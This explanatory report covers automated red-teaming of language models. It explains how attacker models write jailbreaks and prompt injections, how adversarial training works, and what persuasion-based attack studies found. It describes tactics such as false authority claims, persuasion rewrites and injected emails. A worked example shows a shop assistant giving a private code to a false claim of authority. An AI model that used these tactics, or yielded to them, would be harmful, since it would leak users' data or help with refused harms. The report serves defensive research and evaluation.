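# Language models that generate manipulation tactics to test and train other models

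## How one language model attacks another

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the models they release to refuse certain requests and to take instructions only from certain people, but this training has gaps. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find the gaps before others do. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. Since about 2022, developers have also used a second language model, the attacker model, to write messages meant to make the first one, the target model, fail. A judge (a program, another model or a person) decides whether each attack succeeded.

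Successful attacks show where the target is weak, and developers can also train the target on them so that it learns to resist. This is called adversarial training, and a target trained this way is called a defender. Many of the attacks that work against current models are ordinary persuasive prose. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means talking people into giving up access or information. An attacker model therefore needs tactics. A tactic is a general way of influencing the target, such as claiming authority or escalating a request in small steps, rather than the wording of a particular message.

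### Why a model does the attacking

The most obvious reason to use a language model as the attacker is cost. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argued that paying people to write test messages limits both the number of tests and their variety. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with 38,961 attacks by human red-teamers, a large collection for manual work. Perez and colleagues' attacker model wrote half a million test questions from a one-line prompt.

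Speed is another reason to have a model write the attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind found its first successful attacks on the Gemini models by hand but then could not keep up. The same message may work on one run and fail on the next, new versions of the model arrive quickly, and each attack takes a person a long time to write.

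An attacker model can write new messages against each new version of a model, in the quantities that training requires. A fixed list of known attacks becomes less useful because developers soon tune their models to it, and a good score is then weak evidence of robustness. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on their static test set failed when the attacks were changed slightly. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

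Human testers are still useful. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions in their human-written comparison set were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the model-generated questions. They took this difference as a sign that people and models uncover different failures.

### The attack loop

A run starts with a goal and a statement of what the attacker controls. In the tests that Shi and colleagues describe, the goal was to get an assistant with access to a user's email or calendar to pass on private data, such as a passport number. The attacker controlled the content of one retrieved email or calendar entry and did not know the private data in advance.

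The attacker then picks a tactic, either from a list researchers supply or by trial and error, and writes a message. The target receives the message in a setting that the testers have made as close to normal use as they can. It responds with text or an action, such as sending an email.

The judge scores this response, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the email tests, a short program was enough. It checked whether the assistant had called the right function, with the attacker's address and the private data in the right places. Judging whether advice is harmful is much harder, and developers mostly use a classifier or another language model for it. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the same attacks with different judging procedures and got average success rates of 68.3%, 26.8% and 20.0%.

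After the verdict the attacker revises its attempt, and it improves faster with detailed feedback than with a bare "no". Shi and colleagues therefore tried giving it more information. In one set-up the attacker received the probability that the target would produce the wanted response, and a critic model suggested changes. In another, which assumed no inside access, a program counted how many edits separated the target's actual output from the wanted function call, so that a near miss scored better than an irrelevant reply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a method that gives the attacker even more information when testing a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the target and returns its full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to rewrite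 the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so the company's own attacker has an advantage.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the attacker itself. A program rewards the attacker for each success and adjusts its parameters to make similar messages more likely, so the attacker is more effective when it starts its next run.

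Last, the system stores the goal, the message, the response and the verdict. Developers can use this record to test later versions of the target, train the defender or generate more attacks. Shi and colleagues gave a model successful earlier attacks and had it adapt them to new scenarios. They used the thousands of varied attacks it produced mainly to train Gemini 2.5.

### What the attacker can win

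A jailbreak is a message or conversation that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as advice on committing a crime. The model has failed if its answer contains that help, regardless of who asked for it.

In a prompt injection, a model wrongly obeys an instruction from an untrusted source, often one hidden in a web page, email or file. The resulting action may be harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email, but the model has followed an instruction from the wrong source. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model that never produced a harmful sentence could still be vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for instructions from a third party, neither the user nor the model, while Shi and colleagues also include "direct" injections, which users type themselves, and count jailbreaks among them.

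An attacker can also try to change what the target says is true. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) examines how persuasive conversation shifts models' answers, and cites earlier work in which models under sustained pressure asserted that the Earth is flat. The usual test is to ask a question, argue against the answer, and ask again. The test records only what the model outputs, so the term "stated belief" leaves open whether the model holds beliefs in any fuller sense. Here the judge needs to know which answer is correct, because changing an answer in response to good evidence is not a failure.

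These aims overlap in practice. An attacker may first lead the target to accept a false claim about who is writing, then use that claim to get help or obedience.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers took their vocabulary for these attacks from the study of influence on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can examine and reject. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information to bypass or weaken the person's capacity to reason. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

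They took the division from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which concedes that it is hard to maintain in practice because many conversations mix good reasons with pressure. Manipulation is also hard to define. A popular definition is influence that bypasses rationality, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without bypassing their rationality, and that taking someone's word for something involves little conscious reasoning yet is usually innocent.

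*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation as covertly exploiting vulnerabilities in an agent's decision-making. Because the definition covers any "agent", it can be applied to a target model without settling whether the model has feelings or a will. A message persuades a model if it changes the model's output by communicating something. It manipulates the model if the change comes from a falsehood, or from a weakness that lets the message succeed without a good reason. For example, an unverifiable claim to be the manager gives the target no good reason to comply but may still change its reply.

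Manipulating a model differs from manipulating a person in two ways. First, Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulating people wrongs them even when it fails, because it disregards their right to think for themselves. When the target is a model, the harm that matters falls mostly on others, such as the user whose email leaks. Second, some attacks on models have no human counterpart. One method in the Gemini tests appended random fragments of text and kept whichever raised the chance of success. This exploits a weakness, but it is hard to call it persuasion because the fragments communicate nothing.

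### Attack success rates

"Attack success rate" has at least two common meanings, and results are easy to misread if the reader doesn't know which one applies. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If an attacker makes 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios, and 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 4 scenarios, the per-attempt rate is 4% and the per-scenario rate is 40%.

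Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far the two can drift apart. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of tries per request in one published jailbreak study, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, the researchers used no manipulation tactic. They sent each unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one reply as a success.

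The per-scenario rate is closer to the real risk when an attacker can retry easily and a single leak does the damage, provided the test allows about as many tries as a real attacker would have. The per-attempt rate is the better guide when the attacker has only one chance. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red includes both kinds of figure, 84% of scenarios in one test and 0.05% of attempts in another, but the tests had different targets, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

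Shi and colleagues report a stricter variant of the per-attempt rate. They tested a single fixed message on 500 held-out conversations, meaning ones that had not been used to write it. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, the best message succeeded in over 70% of them in every setting they tried.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's chat assistant helps customers with their orders. The shop has given the assistant a staff discount code and instructed it to keep the code private. The attacker writes as a customer, cannot change the shop's instructions, and wins if the code appears in a reply. The judge is a program that searches each reply for the code.

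The attacker first asks for the code directly, and the assistant declines. On the second attempt, the attacker tries false authority, claiming a position in the company that would entitle it to the code. The assistant cannot check the claim and gives out the code.

| | Direct request | False authority |
|---|---|---|
| Target's reply | Declines, offers help with an order | Reveals the code |
| Judge's verdict | 0 | 1 |
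| Attacker's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Defender's reward | 1 | 0 |

The second attempt becomes a training item. It consists of the shop's instructions, the conversation up to and including the attack, and the reply the assistant should have given. In that reply, the assistant says that it cannot share codes in the chat or confirm anyone's role there, that staff should use their internal channel, and that it is happy to help with an order. Training makes this reply more likely in that situation.

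Verdicts on how well an attack worked can also train the attacker. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker writes several versions of a request and learns to prefer the most effective version over the least effective one. The most effective version also replaces the original request in the defender's training data.

Under the rewards in the table, an assistant that refused every message would collect the full reward each time but be useless to the shop. Developers use the term "over-refusal" for a milder form of this, in which a model turns down legitimate requests because they look like attacks. The shop therefore also needs items where the right reply is a straight answer, such as a customer asking about a sale the shop has advertised. It would also be sensible to make the code work only once. OpenAI compares an agent of this sort to a customer-service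 worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give because it expects some callers to mislead them.

### The training objective

One item about one false title may teach the defender very little about other titles or other tactics. Adversarial training in its general form asks for more:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\max_{m\in M(s)} L(\theta; s, m)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the defender's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A scenario $s$ fixes the task, the instructions and what counts as failure, and the developers draw scenarios from the distribution $D$. The attacker may send any message $m$ in the set $M(s)$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the defender does when it receives $m$. In the shop, it should be high if the code leaks or if a genuine customer doesn't get help. The inner maximum is the loss from the attacker's best permitted message, and the expectation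 $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over scenarios. The outer minimum means choosing parameters that make this average as small as possible.

The formula comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. For classifiers, $M(s)$ contains only slightly altered copies of an input, and the correct label stays the same. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) explains that, with language models, researchers treat a prompt mainly as a trigger for bad output. The prompt need not resemble any original, so the set of permitted messages is enormous.

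Nobody can search all of it. The attacker model supplies the best message it has found, $\hat m$, and since $\hat m$ is only one member of the set,

$$L(\theta; s, \hat m)\ \le\ \max_{m\in M(s)} L(\theta; s, m).$$

A model with a low loss against the attacker used in training may therefore still have a high loss against a better attacker. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

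The most effective attack message also changes as the defender learns. *SecPO* (2026) argues that an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, learned to withstand weak attacks but not ones adapted to it, because it was trained on a fixed set of simulated injections. Attacking the latest version of the defender at every training step would address this, but it is expensive. *SecPO* considers it almost infeasible for anyone outside the leading companies to retrain an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender. Shi and colleagues, who had the resources, found that training on generated attacks made Gemini harder to attack with no noticeable loss on other tasks, though they do not consider this training a sufficient defence by itself.

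### Origins, and the attacker that repeats itself

The method goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. Gopher generated half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%.

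The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, the success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker kept repeating one pattern that worked. Such results are of limited use to a developer, since thousands of failures may come from a single weakness.

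Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took up this problem at OpenAI. They first had a language model produce a wide range of attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. Then they trained the attacker to make several attempts in a row at each goal, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

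$R_{\text{success}}$ is the judge's score. $R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal, which helps because the samples already differ from one another. $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies from the second attempt on and falls the more the new message resembles the most similar earlier one. This comparison leaves out the part that reflects the topic, so the attacker earns nothing for reusing a trick on a new subject. $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding, which is an easy way to make a message look different. The terms are multiplied, so a poor score on one lowers the whole reward.

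Researchers tested jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were smaller models without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to attack. An attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning succeeded in 96% of attempts but scored 0.02 for diversity, where 0 means identical messages. An attacker that only followed a prompt succeeded in 1% of attempts and scored 0.24. The full method succeeded in 79% and scored 0.14. Its lead over plain reinforcement learning was larger when only diversity of style was measured, at 0.48 against 0.05.

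Those success figures come from a general filter for unsafe content. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had produced what each goal specifically called for, their multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time, because they had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore the goal. The prompt-injection tests avoided this problem by measuring success only with the goal's own question. In those tests, the full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the attacker that only followed a prompt.

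## A catalogue of human persuasion techniques turned into test prompts

Researchers can get varied attacks by giving the attacker a list of tactics and making it use each one, rather than rewarding it for variety as Beutel and colleagues did. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, took such a list from research on how people influence one another. Most automated jailbreaks of the time used gibberish strings found by optimisation, or wrapped a request in an invented scene or role. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary persuasion, of the kind a non-expert might try, would also work.

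### The 40 techniques

The catalogue draws on 20 works from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. It groups 40 techniques into broad strategies (13 by the paper's count, though its table lists 15). Each entry has a name, a definition and an example of someone using the technique to urge a smoker to quit. The techniques include logical appeal, expert endorsement, storytelling, time pressure, threats and false promises.

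Zeng and colleagues class 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, depending on whether they have negative effects on the recipient. This division differs from the one between rational persuasion and manipulation. Anchoring, priming and confirmation bias count as ethical, although all three exploit biases. The prompts could also cite invented authorities and figures, so a message labelled "evidence-based persuasion" might contain no real evidence. Many of the "ethical" prompts were therefore manipulative in the sense this report uses.

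### Training a model to rewrite requests

The attacker had to rewrite a plain harmful request using a named persuasion technique. Zeng and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to do this, but its safety training sometimes made it decline or change the request's meaning. For example, it turned a request about self-harm into one about coping with distress.

They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5, continuing its training on 120 examples, three for each technique. All the examples were rewrites of a single forbidden question, but the trained model could still rewrite requests on other subjects. Three people checked 240 of its prompts and found that 92.9% used the assigned technique correctly. At most 10% overlapped with any one older method, such as asking the target to play a role.

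### Which techniques worked

The first test was a broad scan of GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues took 14 categories of use that OpenAI's policies forbid and had GPT-4 write three requests for each. The attacker then wrote 20 versions of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but not the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding in over 60% of attempts in some categories, while threats worked comparatively poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often, and those about hate, harassment and violence less often, perhaps because developers had clearer guidelines for recognising that content.

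The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, while the opposite was true of negative emotional appeals. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

### How many tries the attacker had

For the second test, the researchers retrained the attacker on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan and gave it 50 requests from an existing test set. In each round, it tried the 40 techniques one after another, each in a new conversation, and stopped at the first success. It had up to ten rounds, or up to 400 messages, per request.

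After three rounds, the attacker had succeeded on 68% of the requests with Llama 2 7B Chat, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. After ten rounds, the figures were 92%, 94% and 92%. PAIR, an earlier method in which an attacker model revises its own messages, reached 30%, 42% and 54% using about as many messages as the three rounds did.

These rates count a scenario as a success if any of up to 400 tries works, which is a generous allowance. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, about one success in 160 messages would be enough to produce a 92% rate. Real chances vary by request and technique, but an attack could reach 92% even if nearly all its messages failed.

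Repetition may also explain part of the 92% result. Zeng and colleagues report no comparison with plain requests sent equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues got most plain requests past the same Llama 2 model by repetition alone, though with the model set to answer more randomly. The broad scan is better evidence that the techniques matter, since it counted every prompt separately.

### Were stronger models easier to persuade?

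Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better. They base this on GPT-4 doing worse than GPT-3.5 in the early rounds, but the evidence is thin. The test used 50 requests, and the gap after three rounds was one request. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable, also by one request.

Anthropic's models don't fit the pattern either. The attacker never succeeded against Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may have helped, but did not test this. The Claude models were not robust in general, however, as hand-written templates built around imaginary scenes succeeded against Claude 2 in 376 of 3,850 attempts.

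### The defences

Zeng and colleagues did not test filters that look for gibberish, because these are of little use against fluent prose. They tested defences that paraphrase the incoming message or split its words into unusual pieces ("retokenising"). They also tested several that make random changes to the message and check whether the target's response changes, but none of this second group brought the attack's success rate on GPT-4 below 80%.

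They then designed three defences specifically against persuasion. The simplest was an added instruction telling the target that it is not easily persuaded. In the other two, a second model reduced each message to its core request before the target received it. One of these summarisers was GPT-4 with a short prompt, and the other was a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task. The last column of the table gives GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10.

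| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenising | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summariser works because it removes the persuasion, and the target already refuses the plain request. But it also strips detail from legitimate messages, which makes the target much less helpful. The added instruction reduces helpfulness much less but stops fewer attacks.

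The 2% is probably a best case, because half of the summariser's 100 training examples were attacks from the same pool of 230 that had trained the attacker, so it had seen very similar messages. But the summariser also held PAIR and a gibberish-based method to 8% or less on every model tested, without having trained on either.

### The catalogue in five languages

The models in these tests are now several generations old, but researchers still use the catalogue. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, applied it to a gap in safety testing, most of which takes place in English. They chose six techniques:

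- logical appeal
- authority endorsement
- misrepresentation, which disguises the purpose of a request
- anchoring, which opens with a statement that colours what follows
- priming, which uses context to encourage cooperation
- confirmation bias, which invites the target to agree with something it supposedly already believes

GPT-5.1 rewrote 300 harmful questions with each technique, using only a definition and two examples, so there was no need to train an attacker as Zeng and colleagues had. Google Translate then translated the 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, bringing the total to 9,000.

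The five main targets were small open models: Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English. Each prompt was tried once. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies, and a 4 or a 5 counted as a success, a looser standard than in 2024. In a check of 400 replies, its scores gave success rates 4 to 8 points higher than human ratings did, depending on the language.

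| Technique | Four Indian languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Authority endorsement | 71% | 65% |
| Logical appeal | 69% | 71% |
| Misrepresentation | 68% | 74% |
| Anchoring | 67% | 67% |
| Priming | 65% | 65% |
| Confirmation bias | 57% | 57% |

Authority and logic again did well, and confirmation bias came last in every language. The order at the top is less certain, because authority endorsement ranks low in English largely due to its 33% success rate on Sarvam-M. Without that model, authority, logic and misrepresentation all average between 72% and 73% in English.

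Averaged over techniques, the success rate was 72% in Hindi, about 66% in English, Bengali and Marathi, and 59% in Punjabi. This ranking is skewed by one model, Nanda, on which 68% of the Hindi prompts succeeded but only 26% of the Bengali ones. Without Nanda, Bengali has the highest rate.

A model with a low success rate in Punjabi isn't necessarily safer in that language. Mondal and colleagues suggest that its Punjabi may be too weak for its replies to count as harmful. In one test, they sent Punjabi prompts about illegal activity with an instruction to answer in English, and the success rate rose from 69% to 82%.

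They also ran the physical harm prompts, in the Indian languages, on two other models. The rate was 46.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.1% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 75% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in the same category. Here the larger Llama model was harder to persuade, contrary to what Zeng and colleagues had suggested. None of this shows how the most capable models of 2026 would respond.

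### How much of the effect is persuasion

Unlike the ten-round test of 2024, *IndicSafeEval* compares rewritten requests with plain ones, trying each once on three models. In the Indian languages, rewriting raised the success rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3, 31.6 for Gemma 3 and 11.0 for Llama 3.1. The gain for Llama was small because plain requests already worked 58% of the time. In English, where plain requests worked on Llama 27% of the time, rewriting raised the rate by about 40 points.

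For political lobbying, the plain requests succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three models, averaged over the five languages. The models rarely refused these requests to begin with, so a high success rate in this category is not evidence that the persuasion techniques work. The rewritten versions succeeded somewhat less often than the plain ones.

Even a large gain over the plain request doesn't show that persuasion caused it, because the rewrite may differ in other ways. It is usually longer, it may sound more academic, and it may ask how something is generally done instead of asking for help to do it. The instructions to GPT-5.1 called for more detail and an analytical tone for every technique. Any of these changes could make a model more likely to answer. Separating their effects from that of persuasion requires a matched control prompt, which keeps everything the same except the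 persuasive element.

Mondal and colleagues tested expert endorsement and authority endorsement separately. The two techniques belong to the same strategy in the catalogue and differ mainly in whether the message cites an expert or an institution. On Qwen3 in the Indian languages, authority endorsement succeeded 82% of the time and expert endorsement 44%, compared with 38% for plain requests. On Gemma 3, expert endorsement did worse than plain requests. Other differences between the two sets of prompts are at least as likely to explain these results as the models' sensitivity to the kind of authority cited.

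### What a fixed list leaves out

A catalogue's main advantage is that anyone can check what a test covered. A developer can see which techniques the attacker tried on which subjects, find the weak combinations, and run the same set of tests on the next model. Shared labels also let readers see that appeals to authority and logic did well in both 2024 and 2026, even though the success rates aren't comparable.

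But testing every technique on the list may not test each one fully. Foot-in-the-door, for instance, means starting with a small request and building up to a larger one, which takes a conversation. Zeng and colleagues tested it in single messages, though they acknowledge that such techniques depend on earlier turns. They also gave every technique equal weight and never combined two on purpose, whereas real users favour some techniques and mix them.

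The list is also limited to what people have noticed about persuading other people. A language model may have weaknesses that no human shares, and a search restricted to 40 labels isn't designed to find them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes automated red-teaming as a search through possible prompts and notes that such searches scale well but often lack diversity. It recommends using named strategies to direct the search and successful prompts to identify new strategies. That requires an attacker with some freedom to choose its own tactics.

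## A controlled test of seven persuasion principles

Neither study of the persuasion catalogue used matched control prompts, so neither could show how much of the effect came from persuasion itself. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that effect in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The study tests the seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is a co-author.

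The experiment tests whether a persuasive cue can cause a model to help with something it would otherwise refuse, as model-generated attacks appear to show. People wrote all the prompts, so this is not automated red-teaming.

### Seven pairs of prompts

The researchers wrote two prompts for each principle. The treatment prompt contained a cue for that principle, such as a sign of expertise. The control prompt was similar in length, tone and context but lacked the cue.

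Every prompt asked for help making a regulated substance. To avoid picking convenient examples, the researchers started from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the entries by category and ran a pilot test on every candidate. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, using only substances that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This left room for the rates to move, but the results therefore describe borderline requests and don't show what would happen with requests that models always refuse.

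The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and belong to their makers' smaller and cheaper lines. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt make 252 combinations. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

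Repeating each prompt that many times gives a precise estimate of how often a model complies with it. But the test uses only one pair of prompts for each principle, so the repetitions don't show how much the wording matters. A different appeal to authority might have worked much better or much worse.

### Scoring partial help

Newer models often give some of the requested information and hold back the rest, so the researchers scored replies on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named ingredients but withheld key details, such as quantities, counted as partial compliance, and one that described a method with specific details counted as full compliance. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the headline rates include both partial and full compliance. The scale measures how specific a reply is, not whether its chemistry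 is correct.

A language model judge scored the conversations. Two people independently rated a sample of 70, and the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. That is good agreement for a three-level scale, but a correlation can be high even if the judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a difference between treatment and control rather than create one. A judge that was more lenient towards the treatment replies would be a bigger problem, and 70 conversations are too few to rule that out for each principle.

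### What the cues added

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the treatment prompts. It rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Each rate in the table comes from 9,000 conversations, pooled across the three models and six substances.

| Principle | Cue in the treatment prompt | Control | Treatment | Rise (points) |
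|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a smaller, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | Shared identity or kinship | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A recognised expert is involved | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

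The consistency across principles is the best evidence that the cues matter. If the cues had no effect and each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise in only about one in 128 such studies.

The treatment rates are misleading without the controls. Scarcity had a higher treatment rate than unity (63% versus 45%), but its cue had a smaller effect. The scarcity cue added 9 points to a control rate of 54%, while the unity cue added 22 points.

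Whether unity or social proof had the larger effect depends on the measure. Unity raised compliance by 22 percentage points and social proof by 19. But social proof started from a much higher baseline, so there were fewer refusals left to prevent. Its cue reduced refusals per 100 conversations from 43 under the control prompt to 24, a 44% drop. The unity cue reduced them from 77 to 55, a 29% drop.

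Single comparisons can also show much larger effects than the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* highlights a unity test in which compliance rose from 6% to 66%. The test covered one model and one substance, and the rise was nearly three times the average for unity.

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles. Authority, for example, raised compliance with a drug request from 4.7% to 95.2% in their preliminary study, described below, but a different authority prompt added only 10 points in the main study. Commitment ranked first in both studies, but its treatment and control prompts were also the least closely matched, because the treatment included an extra exchange.

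### Persuasive prompts against plain ones

The control rates range from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same throughout. This 38-point spread comes entirely from differences in wording that contained no persuasive cue, and it is more than twice the average effect of the principles.

In the published example, the control for commitment is the request alone, which succeeded 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity succeeded less often, between 26% and 45% of the time, so asking directly would apparently have worked better than using any of these four. Their cues raised compliance only relative to their own controls, which placed the request in a similar setting that was apparently less favourable than asking directly.

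This doesn't undermine the causal result, because a matched control is the right comparison for finding out whether a cue has an effect. But it weakens Meincke and colleagues' practical conclusion that a malicious user needs only familiar persuasion tactics, not technical skill. Their figures support that conclusion for commitment, social proof and scarcity, which all beat the plain request. For the other four principles, the figures show that a cue can have an effect, but not that it gives an attacker an advantage.

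### The earlier study and the role of reasoning

The preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested one older model, GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering. It used two requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug, and ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt version. Across the 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, more than twice the rise in the main study.

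Reasoning may not be what made the newer models harder to persuade. The researchers also ran a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model that doesn't reason either.

| Target | Reasoning | Control | Treatment | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 33.4% | 72.1% | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 23% | 33% | 10 |
| Three newer models | Yes | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

GPT-4o showed a smaller effect than the reasoning models. Its figures cover seven requests instead of two and leave out 22 of the 49 pairings of request and principle, in which the control prompt always worked or neither prompt ever did. Including those pairings could only make the average increase smaller. Since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, something else made it harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini, and the same factor may have affected the newer models.

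The studies also used different prompts, requests and scoring, and the earlier one recorded only whether the model complied. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the insult was an easier request and that this contributed to the larger effect. Their own data give this little support, as the rise was 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug.

A proper test would run the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* did this for illicit requests, though without persuasion, and the effect of reasoning varied by model and legal setting. With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen-3 8B avoided helping in 76.1% of replies in a Chinese legal setting, up from 71.7%, but in 44.3% in an American one, down from 49.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided helping more often in both settings with reasoning on.

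### Why would human persuasion work on a model?

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the principles work, but they suggest that models pick up the patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep commitments and treat members of their own group leniently. A model that learns to predict this text learns which responses tend to follow such cues. They also suggest that further training on human ratings may strengthen these habits, because raters reward replies that seem helpful, polite and cooperative.

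Two of the authors told Dolan in an interview that a model was more likely to comply when told about a survey of people, while a survey of AI systems had no effect. One would expect this of a habit learned from human behaviour, but they gave no figures, and the preliminary study conflicts with their account. Its social proof prompts cited the behaviour of other language models, and compliance with the drug request still rose from 1.0% to 17.5%.

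Research on social rank offers separate support. Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that AI agents in lower-status roles are more likely to follow harmful requests. Shafaqna's *AI chatbots mirror human power biases, study finds* describes a conference paper with a similar result for GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Instructions to ignore rank partly worked on larger proprietary models but did little for smaller and open ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the habit forms early in training, but it is only indirect evidence, because a habit formed later could also be hard to remove.

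The size of the effect is harder to explain. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments on people. Imitating human habits wouldn't by itself make a model react so much more strongly than humans do, but fragile refusals might. GPT-4o mini's compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the control prompts alone, so small wording changes with no persuasive purpose could also make it comply.

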